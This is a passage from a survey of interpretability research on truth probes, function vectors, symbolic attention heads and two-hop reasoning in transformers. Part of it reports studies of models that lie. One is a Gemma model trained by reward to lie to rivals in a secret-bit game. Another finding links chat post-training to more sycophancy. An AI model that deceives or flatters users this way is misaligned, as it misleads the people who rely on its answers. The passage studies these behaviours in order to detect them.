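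A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so a poor transfer score doesn't rule out a shared direction. This direction is closer to honesty in context. It can't represent literal truth, because it has to put true statements on the honest side in ordinary prompts and on the lying side in inverted ones. The joint probe had also seen both kinds of lying in training, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind. This success is compatible with the failures on left-out tasks, because a direction that works across several domains can exist even if researchers can't find it without examples from each.

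To look for narrower directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and still found directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the others. In a separate test, they erased the linear information about one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly in their own domains but transferred to only some of the other domains. Truth directions therefore seem to overlap unevenly across domains.

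Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, made models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of lying. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B base model, 0.62 in its chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes had stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment shows only that the change in representation and the increase in sycophancy occur together, and the probes transferred weakly even in the base models.

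### Context can reverse the reading

A direction can also stop working during a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers. After a short exchange declaring it "opposite day", the probe's readings on new questions reversed. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that fitting the probe required a direction that stayed the same under this instruction.

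The improved probe still reversed when they replayed certain conversations to the model. In one, the assistant talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe's readings flipped for questions about chakras but stayed roughly the same for basic science. The model's answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

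In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing a fixed belief, which would explain the swings. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and almost absent in the 4B model, so larger models may be more prone to it.

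Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle by which context turns the direction separating true from false. For each statement, they took the difference between the activations that led to a true and a false completion, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. The two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. Adding context also generally moved true and false further apart, so a large angle does not necessarily mean that the activations no longer separate them.

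Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction nearly orthogonal to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Transfer from prompts without the question to prompts with it also dropped sharply at some layers, so the difference was not just an artefact of cosine similarity.

### Telling three causes of failure apart

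When a truth probe fails on new data, the model may lack a concept of truth for that kind of data, or may not have computed whether these particular statements are true. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with truth. Or the model may still represent truth, but along a different direction in the new context. The original probe's score can't distinguish these cases, but two further probes can help.

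| Cause | Score on new data of a probe trained on them | Score on new data of a probe trained on old data with the correlate balanced out |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not computed truth here | Near chance | Near chance |
| The old probe learned a correlate | High | High |
| Context moved the direction | High | Low or reversed |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a single score can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are always the same in ally rounds and opposite in rival rounds, so a probe trained only on ally rounds could be detecting either.

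One Gemma-2-9B model had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the model's rival rounds, but a probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate why the first one failed.

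Good results on honest examples do not establish what a probe detects. Another of Jayabahu's tests compared two probes, one built from ally rounds under the prompt being tested and the other from ally rounds under a reference prompt. Both were perfect on ally rounds under the tested prompt, but on the same rival rounds one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to balance out correlates of correctness without using the new data. Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct can rely on features such as the answer's length. To prevent this, the researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with the right word and the wrong word, so neither the answer's length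 nor the added word predicted the label on its own.

On Gemma-2-2b, this lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.76 on the training dataset, but raised it from 0.65 to 0.74 on one new dataset and from 0.54 to 0.65 on another. The new method did better in five of six such transfers across three models. We'd expect this if the old probes had partly relied on correlates, though the two methods also read activations at different positions. The scores are still modest, so correlates in the answers are probably not the only problem.

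In the conversations about chakras, the truth direction seems more likely to have moved, because training on opposite-day examples did not stop the reversal. The probe could still have been tracking another correlate, since researchers can balance out only the correlates they have thought of. If one direction works in both contexts, and in similar contexts not used to find it, the old probe missed it. If researchers find no such direction but a separate probe works in each context, a moved direction is the better explanation.

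A retrained probe that stays at chance suggests only that the model has not computed the answer at that layer in a form the probe can detect. In a version of the secret-bit game where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of round was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. Before concluding that the information is missing, it is worth checking other layers, a nonlinear probe and the model's own answers. A high score also needs checking, because the new data may contain their own shortcuts. A classifier trained only on the wording can help expose them.

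None of these tests shows that the model uses what the probe detects. When Jayabahu added the direction from the perfect probe to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

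## Changing activations in pretrained language models

Researchers can first find the components that drive a task, instead of starting with a probe, and then check whether those components represent the task abstractly. Most of this work studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites.

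### Patching one attention head

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the answer. They shuffled the answers in such prompts, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt, but replaced one head's output at the last position with its average output over intact prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the right answer:

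$$\text{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}_t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the correct answer, $a$ is the head's output, and $\bar{a}_t$ is its average output over intact prompts for task $t$. If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.20 after the replacement, the effect is 0.15.

Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the heads that scored highest. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept 10. Adding up these heads' average outputs for one task gives a single vector, which they call a function vector:

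$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_t$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. When they added this vector to the residual stream, the models often did the task without any examples. Across six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capital cities and French translations, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vector seems to trigger the task rather than carry it out, because it had much less effect in late layers, where little computation remains.

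Function vectors also worked in prompts unlike those they came from. In 20 other question-and-answer layouts, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6% to 40% when the prompts contained no examples. In sentences that began "When I think of the word", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. These results made it natural to regard a function vector as the model's abstract representation of the task.

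### Variables for arbitrary words

A model could do some of these tasks from memorised associations between words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out with random tokens arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB, which Gary Marcus and colleagues had used in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. After two examples, such as "cup river cup" and "moss lamp moss", the model has to complete a third line, "ink door", with "ink". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right.

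Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages, each with its own attention heads:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two words before it. They pass on the position of the matching word instead of the word itself, so the second "cup" becomes an instance of the variable A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They collect the variables from the ends of the earlier examples and predict the next one, which is A here.
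- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the current line, "ink", and promote it as the answer.

To test this, the researchers patched single heads between prompts that differ either in the rule or in the answer.

| Prompt | Examples | Last line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | cup river cup, moss lamp moss | ink door | ink |
| Other rule, same answer (ABB) | river cup cup, lamp moss moss | door ink | ink |
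| Same rule, other answer (ABA) | cup river cup, moss lamp moss | door ink | door |

One test replaces a head's output in the original prompt with its output from the ABB prompt. If the head carries the word "ink", the answer should not change, because it is the same for both prompts. If the head carries the variable, the model should now repeat the second word of "ink door" and answer "door", which is wrong in both prompts. Copying an answer across can't produce this result, which makes the test unusually convincing. Patching from the prompt in the last row should instead change the answer if the head carries a word, but not if it carries a variable.

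Each test picked out a fairly small set of heads, in the predicted order of layers, and these heads attended to the predicted places. For instance, the abstraction heads attended from the third word to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one type soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get that result.

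The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the particular words, so they aren't purely abstract. But part of each output represents the rule in much the same way when the words change. A linear probe trained to tell the two rules apart on one set of words was at least 98% accurate on prompts made from entirely different words.

Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of abstraction heads. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reproduces the main signatures of such heads in the first layer of a model built to study what causes them to emerge during training.

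The same three stages appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on analogies between letter strings and between words, but often in different heads. For word analogies, the induction heads' scores on synonyms and antonyms were negatively correlated (−0.63), so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. The model may therefore apply the same general strategy through different circuits.

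### Patching between prompts with no words in common

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested in three smaller models whether the variable also affects the answer when the words are new. Wessel patched the outputs of symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example. Some pairs of prompts shared words, and others shared only the rule.

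| Model | ABA accuracy, no patch | Patch from prompt with shared words | Patch from prompt with different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the patch worked just as well when the words differed, so the part of the state that affects the answer appears not to depend on particular words. When the words differed, only about two thirds of the improvement remained in Gemma and about half in Qwen. These two models seem to combine an abstract signal with one tied to particular words.

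Wessel also built a function vector for each rule in Gemma and added it to prompts with no examples, such as "ink door". Adding the ABA vector raised the share of answers that followed ABA from 1% to 86%. When she also removed the retrieval heads, the share fell to 13%, which supports the proposed order of the stages, in which the vector supplies the rule and later heads turn it into a word.

### The heads that drive a task and the heads that represent it

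Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, question whether function vectors are as abstract as they seem. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models on seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and singular and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They chose attention heads in two ways.

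The first measure was the patching score from Todd and colleagues' method, averaged over all the formats. The second was representational similarity analysis, which involves no intervention. For each head, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of their 1,050 prompts. They measured how well these similarities matched a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its output for a French antonym prompt is more similar to its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than to its output for a French synonym prompt. The researchers call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector.

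The two methods identified almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. Their top ten lists had no heads in common in three of the models and one in common in the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The lists overlapped more further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10.

Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Within one question type, function vectors for different concepts in Llama 3.1 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept and more weakly by question format.

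To test the vectors, the researchers gave the models ambiguous prompts that contained three examples of one concept and two of English-to-French translation. In one prompt, the concept was antonyms and the last word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after steering with an antonym vector.

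| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer such as "(d)". The function vectors had therefore carried over the format of the prompts they came from. The concept vectors promoted "sweet" whichever format they came from. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts promoted the Spanish antonym, so they weren't just promoting English words.

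This example makes the concept vectors look somewhat better than they are. Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the steering strength, and across all seven relations concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors from matching prompts. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt had no examples, so they seem to help the model do a task only when the prompt already suggests it.

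Opiełka and colleagues leave two explanations open. The concept heads may detect the task and the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads may be a backup that normally has little influence. Removing the concept heads could help decide between these explanations. It should change the function heads' outputs if the function heads rely on the concept heads to detect the task, but have little effect on those outputs if the concept heads are only a backup.

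### Whether the two findings conflict

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a head's score as a symbolic induction head and its score as a function-vector head on the ABA and ABB tasks. They concluded that these are essentially the same heads, and that function vectors can support symbolic computation. Opiełka and colleagues instead argue that concept vectors, but not function vectors, have the properties of symbols.

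Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments changed different things. Yang and colleagues changed the words but kept the layout, while Opiełka and colleagues changed the type of question and the language. A state can be stable under one change but not the other. For example, a carry state might work for any digits, but only when the numbers are written as numerals. Both results could hold if the heads represent "the same as the first word" for any words, but do so differently in each format.

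The results by Todd and colleagues also fit this. They showed that a vector from one format can work in several others, which is possible even if the formats don't all produce the same vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends function vectors to prompts that specify a task without examples. Opiełka and colleagues cite its finding that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations.

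Still, the function heads' outputs probably aren't entirely specific to one format. Opiełka and colleagues also patched the outputs of single heads from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. In open-ended English prompts, outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, and outputs from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. Later layers can evidently use some of what the multiple-choice outputs carry, even though the vectors as a whole are nearly orthogonal. The sharing is uneven, since patches into multiple-choice prompts had effects of at most 0.02. None of these patches identified the concept heads.

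A more direct test would be to write the ABA task as multiple-choice questions and patch the symbolic induction heads between the two formats. Until someone does this, we can only infer that the heads Yang and colleagues found depend on format, because the correlation of 0.86 comes from one task, and Opiełka and colleagues studied different tasks.

A separate code for each format may matter little for predicting behaviour when training covered all the formats well, because the model could have a good version of the antonym task for each one. We should expect more errors in an unfamiliar format, where the model might have no version that works and the more abstract concept heads might have too little influence to compensate.

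### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B represents an operation in a form that works on both numbers and letters, which can share a structure without sharing any symbols. It used the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and four-digit binary strings. The three operations were next item, previous item and mirror image. The sequences wrap around, so 0 follows 15.

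For the number 3, Shan subtracted the model's activations when asked for the next number from its activations when asked for the previous one:

$$\Delta(3) = h(\text{previous}, 3) - h(\text{next}, 3)$$

She then added this difference to the activations for a prompt asking which letter comes after "i". If the difference represents the change of operation and nothing specific to numbers, the model's answer should shift from "j" towards "h". The number 3 and the letter "i" hold different positions in their sequences ("i" is item 8 if "a" is item 0), so the patch can't work just because the positions match.

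Shan fixed 36 combinations of wording, symbol types and operations and the criteria for success in advance, then used two separately prepared sets of inputs. Five combinations passed on one set and three on the other. The only combination that passed on both changed "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, using one of the two wordings. Changing "previous" to "next" with the same wording passed on only one set. The model did the tasks reliably enough for Shan to test only 12 combinations on the first set and six on the second, so the other 35 combinations can't all be counted as failures to transfer.

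The model's preferences differ depending on whether it is asked for the next letter or the previous one, and Shan measured success by how much of this gap the patch closed. In the successful combination, the patch closed 55% of the gap. Random vectors of the same length closed about 3%, but a difference between the wrong pair of operations closed 29%, so just over half of the patch's effect was not specific to the right operation. Some of this nonspecific effect may have come from pushing the model away from "j" without pushing it towards "h" in particular, which would also narrow the gap.

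The remaining 27 points are good evidence that some of the operation carried over between numbers and letters, though the advantage over the wrong operation was more than twice as large in one direction as in the other. Shan repeated the test of this combination with different software and got the same figures, which makes a software error less likely but adds no evidence about other models or inputs.

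### How patching and steering can mislead

The result of a patch depends on which prompts the researcher compares. Patching between ABA and ABB prompts reveals only components whose outputs differ between the two rules, so it misses components that serve both rules in the same way. Wessel suggests that this is why patching all three types of head from ten-example prompts raised Gemma's accuracy on one-example ABA prompts from 17% to only 88%, compared with the 99% it reached with ten examples.

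A patch can also carry the answer instead of the rule. In that experiment, patching only the retrieval heads raised accuracy to 67%, although these heads are supposed to hold words, not variables. The two prompts had the same last line, so the patch could have carried over the right word. Patching from a prompt with different words, or between prompts where the predicted answer is wrong for both, avoids this problem.

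Wessel multiplied her function vector by 25 before adding it to Gemma's activations. At the vector's original size, only 2% of answers followed ABA, compared with 86% at 25 times that size and 21.5% at 100 times. These results show that the later layers can respond to such a strong signal, but not that the model normally produces one. Opiełka and colleagues used multipliers of 10 and 15, which may have exaggerated the traces of format in their function vectors. But they used the same multipliers for the concept vectors, which still promoted the right words, so strength can't fully explain those traces.

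A head with a low patching score may still matter. Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination, and averaging over all tasks can hide a head that matters for only one task. Opiełka and colleagues note a similar weakness in their similarity analysis, which looked for heads that encode all seven concepts at once. Whole heads may also be the wrong unit, since one head's output can mix a variable with the words that variable stands for. Some methods therefore search for the directions in activation space that carry a variable and change only those.

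## Training from scratch: which data make a rule transfer

Patching a finished language model can show which heads carry a variable, but not why training produced them. The model comes from a single training run, often on text that its developers keep secret, so the heads could result from the text, the architecture or the length of training. Researchers who train small networks themselves can change one of these factors, hold the others fixed and compare the results. They also know exactly which inputs were left out of training, whereas a pretrained model's training data may contain the answer to a question that looks new.

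### The flip rate

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb trained networks on a shorter version of the ABA and ABB task, with only one complete example in each prompt. After "cup river cup ink door", for instance, the network has to answer "ink". Most of the networks were transformers with the layout of GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer language model. Three heads in an early layer behaved like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B.

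The third token settles the rule, because it repeats either the first token or the second. Li and Webb averaged the activations at this position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they then swapped one average for the other at every layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar{e}_{\text{ABA},\ell} + \bar{e}_{\text{ABB},\ell}$$

where $z_\ell$ is the activation at the third token and the two $\bar{e}$ terms are the averages. The tokens in the prompt stay the same. If the network represents the rule in one form for all tokens, and later layers depend on it, the answer should change from "ink" to "door". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives the opposite rule's answer after the swap.

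A high flip rate requires a state that affects the answer and keeps the same form when the tokens change. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network could represent the rule at another position, or in several different forms that averaging combines.

### More varied data, more abstract rules

The flip rate was near 0% in networks trained on 200 examples and 100% in those trained on 100,000 or more. This increase alone isn't very informative, because the networks trained on the fewest examples also failed on ordinary new prompts and so had not learned the task at all.

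Comparing networks that all do well on ordinary new prompts is more revealing. Li and Webb made some tokens exclusive to one role during training. If "cup" only ever appears as an A and "river" only as a B, "cup" in third place is enough to identify the rule as ABA, without any comparison with the earlier tokens. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed near its ceiling however many tokens were exclusive. Li and Webb measured the flip rate here on prompts that reversed the roles, with "river" as an A and "cup" as a B. It fell from 98% with no exclusive tokens to near 0% when every token was exclusive. This shows that the swapped state stopped controlling answers on reversed prompts, but not whether it still controlled them on familiar ones.

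The reversed prompts also tested accuracy. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained without exclusive tokens passed, and networks trained only on exclusive tokens failed. With much larger vocabularies, networks passed even when every token had appeared in only one role in training. This is probably the paper's best evidence that variety produces a rule that transfers, because the reversed prompts departed from the training pattern just as much for these networks as for those that failed. A plausible reason is that storing the roles of thousands of tokens is harder than comparing the third token with the first two.

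Vocabulary size also affected the flip rate, which was 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. At 100 tokens, using ten rules instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%. That comparison isn't entirely clean, because the ten rules were five-token patterns, such as ABCBA, while the two rules were the usual three-token patterns.

Li and Webb took these measurements when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained the small-vocabulary networks far past that point, the flip rate rose sharply, so the lack of variety had delayed the abstract solution but not prevented it. This resembles grokking, except that accuracy on new prompts was already high before the change, so it couldn't have revealed the change. Network size also mattered. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate, compared with 0% for the 12-layer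 network. The small network took longer to become accurate, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

### How much the architecture matters

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% when each position had its own perceptron weights, and when attention used one set of weights instead of the usual three. It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the usual way of scoring matches between positions. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs. As with the transformer, its flip rate fell as more tokens became exclusive, and it passed and failed the reversed-role test under similar conditions. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

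The results were similar on a second task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". The flip rate for the link between a name and its attribute was 100% in both architectures. In the transformer, it fell to 44% when each token was restricted to one role, either name or attribute.

Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their experiments support this for short prompts with a fixed layout. The architecture could still matter a great deal for longer inputs, because a plain perceptron has separate weights for each position, so whatever it learns about the third token would not carry over to the tenth. The perceptron in their experiments also kept one helpful feature of the transformer, which is that each token had the same vector wherever it appeared.

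### Chaining two facts

In the ABA task, the prompt contains everything the rule applies to. A harder case is a rule that must combine facts stored in the network's weights. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a network needs the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call each lookup a hop. They call Michelle the bridge entity because she connects the two facts without being named in the prompt.

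In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each. The network trained on all 40,000 facts individually and on many two-hop examples, each combining two facts. The two-hop examples used only 95% of the facts. The network saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only individually. In-distribution questions paired facts from the 95% in combinations missing from training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) questions paired two isolated facts.

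An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on in-distribution questions was then at most 9.2%. It answered those questions almost perfectly after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Learning speed depended on the number of two-hop examples per fact, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. With nine examples for each of the 38,000 facts used in combinations, a network that memorises has to store 342,000 two-hop answers as well as the 40,000 facts. A network that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the difference grows with the number of examples per fact. With 18 per fact, accuracy on in-distribution questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

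### Why the second hop fails

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by patching activations and by using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate activation to see which token it makes most likely. In the first five layers, the trained network looks up the first fact and holds "Michelle" at the position of "wife". It also carries "born in" to the fifth layer at that phrase's own position. The remaining layers use both to look up 1964. Early in training, the state holding "Michelle" had little influence on the answer, which suggests that the network was recalling a memorised answer directly from the question.

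This circuit stores facts in two places. The lower layers must store every fact, because the network is trained on each one individually. The upper layers only have to store facts that come second in some two-hop training example. Isolated facts never do, so training doesn't lead the network to store them there. When a question pairs two isolated facts, the network still forms the state for the bridge entity, but its upper layers don't contain the second fact. The network with separate adders for units and tens has a similar flaw.

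A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people is older. The network looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in higher layers. It therefore needed only one store of facts, and it answered correctly about isolated facts. Whether a transformer generalises to isolated facts thus depends on whether the task lets it look them up in parallel.

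In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two hops separately, using questions in which only one fact was isolated. Their networks eventually succeeded when the isolated fact came first, but never when it came second. In another experiment, they removed some facts from second place in the two-hop examples but kept them in first place. The network then failed on questions that needed these facts second, although it could still use them first.

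The first hop transfers because each position in these transformers receives information only from earlier ones. The activations at "wife" are identical whether the text stops there or continues with "was born in", so training on a single fact also trains the first half of the chain. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it is a by-product of the overlap. That seems too harsh, since the network then uses the bridge entity it has found. But the success was fragile, appearing when 80% of the facts occurred in two-hop examples and not when 50% or 30% did.

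In their study, a concept also became decodable before the network could use it. While the network was still memorising, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases where it came from a fact used in combinations. To find out when the network could use that state, Ye and colleagues moved it between questions. For example, the state at "wife" in a question about Barack's wife could be moved into a question about the birthplace of John's boss. If the state represents Michelle in a form that later layers can use, the network should answer with Michelle's birthplace. Such transplants almost never worked during memorisation, but they did once the network could generalise. Around the same time, the states for one bridge entity became similar in direction across questions, so later layers received much the same state for Michelle whether the question described her as Barack's wife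 or as Malia's mother.

### Showing every fact in the second position

If the second hop fails because training never presents isolated facts in that role, presenting them there might repair it. Venuto and Venuto (2026) tried this in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* without changing the architecture. In a two-hop question, the first entity, the first relation and the second relation occupy positions one, two and three. A fact shown by itself starts at position one, so its relation sits at position two, as in a first hop. They added another copy of every fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, but no combinations of isolated facts. The placeholder moves the entity, such as "Michelle", to position two, where the bridge entity's state forms in a two-hop question, and the relation, such as "born in", to position three.

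Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts rose from near zero to perfect, again after a long delay. Three ablations each removed one part of the new training data.

| Training data | Accuracy on pairs of isolated facts |
|---|---|
| Original data | Near zero |
| All facts also shown in second position | Complete |
| Only the isolated facts shown in second position | No transfer |
| All other facts, but only some isolated facts, shown in second position | Partial |
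| All facts shown in second position, but no two-hop examples | None, and none on in-distribution questions either |

The third row is surprising because the network still couldn't combine the isolated facts, even though they were in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the other facts link the two formats, since they appear both behind the placeholder and in two-hop examples. This overlap encourages the network to use the same lookup for both formats. Without it, the network could treat the placeholder format as a separate task. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is accuracy. Tracing the circuit again would show whether the upper layers now store the isolated facts.

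The complete success came in a small, dense world with 200 entities and 20 relations. In a world as large as the one Wang and colleagues used, accuracy on isolated facts rose later and had not reached its maximum when training ended. Showing only some of the isolated facts in second position gave no generalisation there. Longer training might change both results.

Rules have so far transferred less well when the training text is written in ordinary sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They kept some of these people out of every two-hop example and tried nine ways of enriching the training data, most of which added two-hop statements about the other people. The best raised accuracy on two-hop questions about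 the other people to 76%, but accuracy for the people left out stayed at 1–2% under all nine. In one condition, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the people left out, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure there.

Two further results suggest that the models had learned something narrow even about the people in the two-hop examples. The models' accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2%. When the added statements always named the bridge entity, accuracy on two-hop questions stayed at 2%, presumably because the models never had to identify that person.

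Karmim and colleagues infer that a model has to see an individual in combinations before it can reason about that individual in this way. Venuto and Venuto's result contradicts this as a general claim, since none of their isolated facts appeared in a combination. The inference may still hold for ordinary text, where no fixed position marks the second hop. Each invented person had five biographies with the facts in different orders, so varying where a fact appears doesn't seem to be enough.

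### A remedy that can create a shortcut

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) give a different diagnosis in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. The usual training data do not require the network to connect "Michelle" as the answer to one question with "Michelle" as the subject of another. They therefore added examples in which the network reads the name of a bridge entity, such as Michelle, and repeats it. With this identity bridge, the network answered two-hop questions correctly even though its training data contained no two-hop examples.

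The network may be adding up scores rather than chaining facts. Lin and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer model in which each input token contributes a score to every possible answer, and the model sums these scores. After training on repetition and birth years, the token "Michelle" contributes high scores to the answers "Michelle" and "1964". After training on marriages, "Barack" contributes a high score to "Michelle". Gradient descent tends towards solutions in which different tokens' scores share a pattern, so "Barack" also comes to contribute a raised score to "1964". The relation words only determine whether the answer should be a person or a year. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a large enough world with one relation at each hop, this model answers every two-hop question correctly with the identity bridge and none without it.

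The shortcut links Barack directly to 1964, his wife Michelle's birth year. It works while Barack has only one relation that leads to a birth year, but if he also has a boss and a neighbour, adding up separate scores gives the model little basis for choosing among their birth years. Accuracy fell steadily in the simplified model, GPT-2 and three more modern designs as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also brought the state for "Barack's wife" closer to the state for "Michelle", as we'd expect if the network had begun to find the bridge entity.

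Venuto and Venuto tested an adapted identity bridge in their small world, with 20 relations available at both hops and no two-hop examples. Accuracy was zero on both in-distribution and OOD questions. This fits the decline with complexity, but it doesn't show how the identity bridge would perform alongside two-hop examples.

### Running the same layers again

Another remedy is to give the network a single store of facts that it can use twice. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their transformer share weights with the first four. The network then generalised to isolated facts, although much more slowly than to in-distribution questions.

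Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this idea with recurrent-depth transformers, which pass activations through the same block of layers several times. With one pass through four layers, the network failed completely on isolated facts. With two passes it succeeded after about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, never got any of these questions right. The bridge entity was decodable in that network too, so it was again failing at the second lookup.

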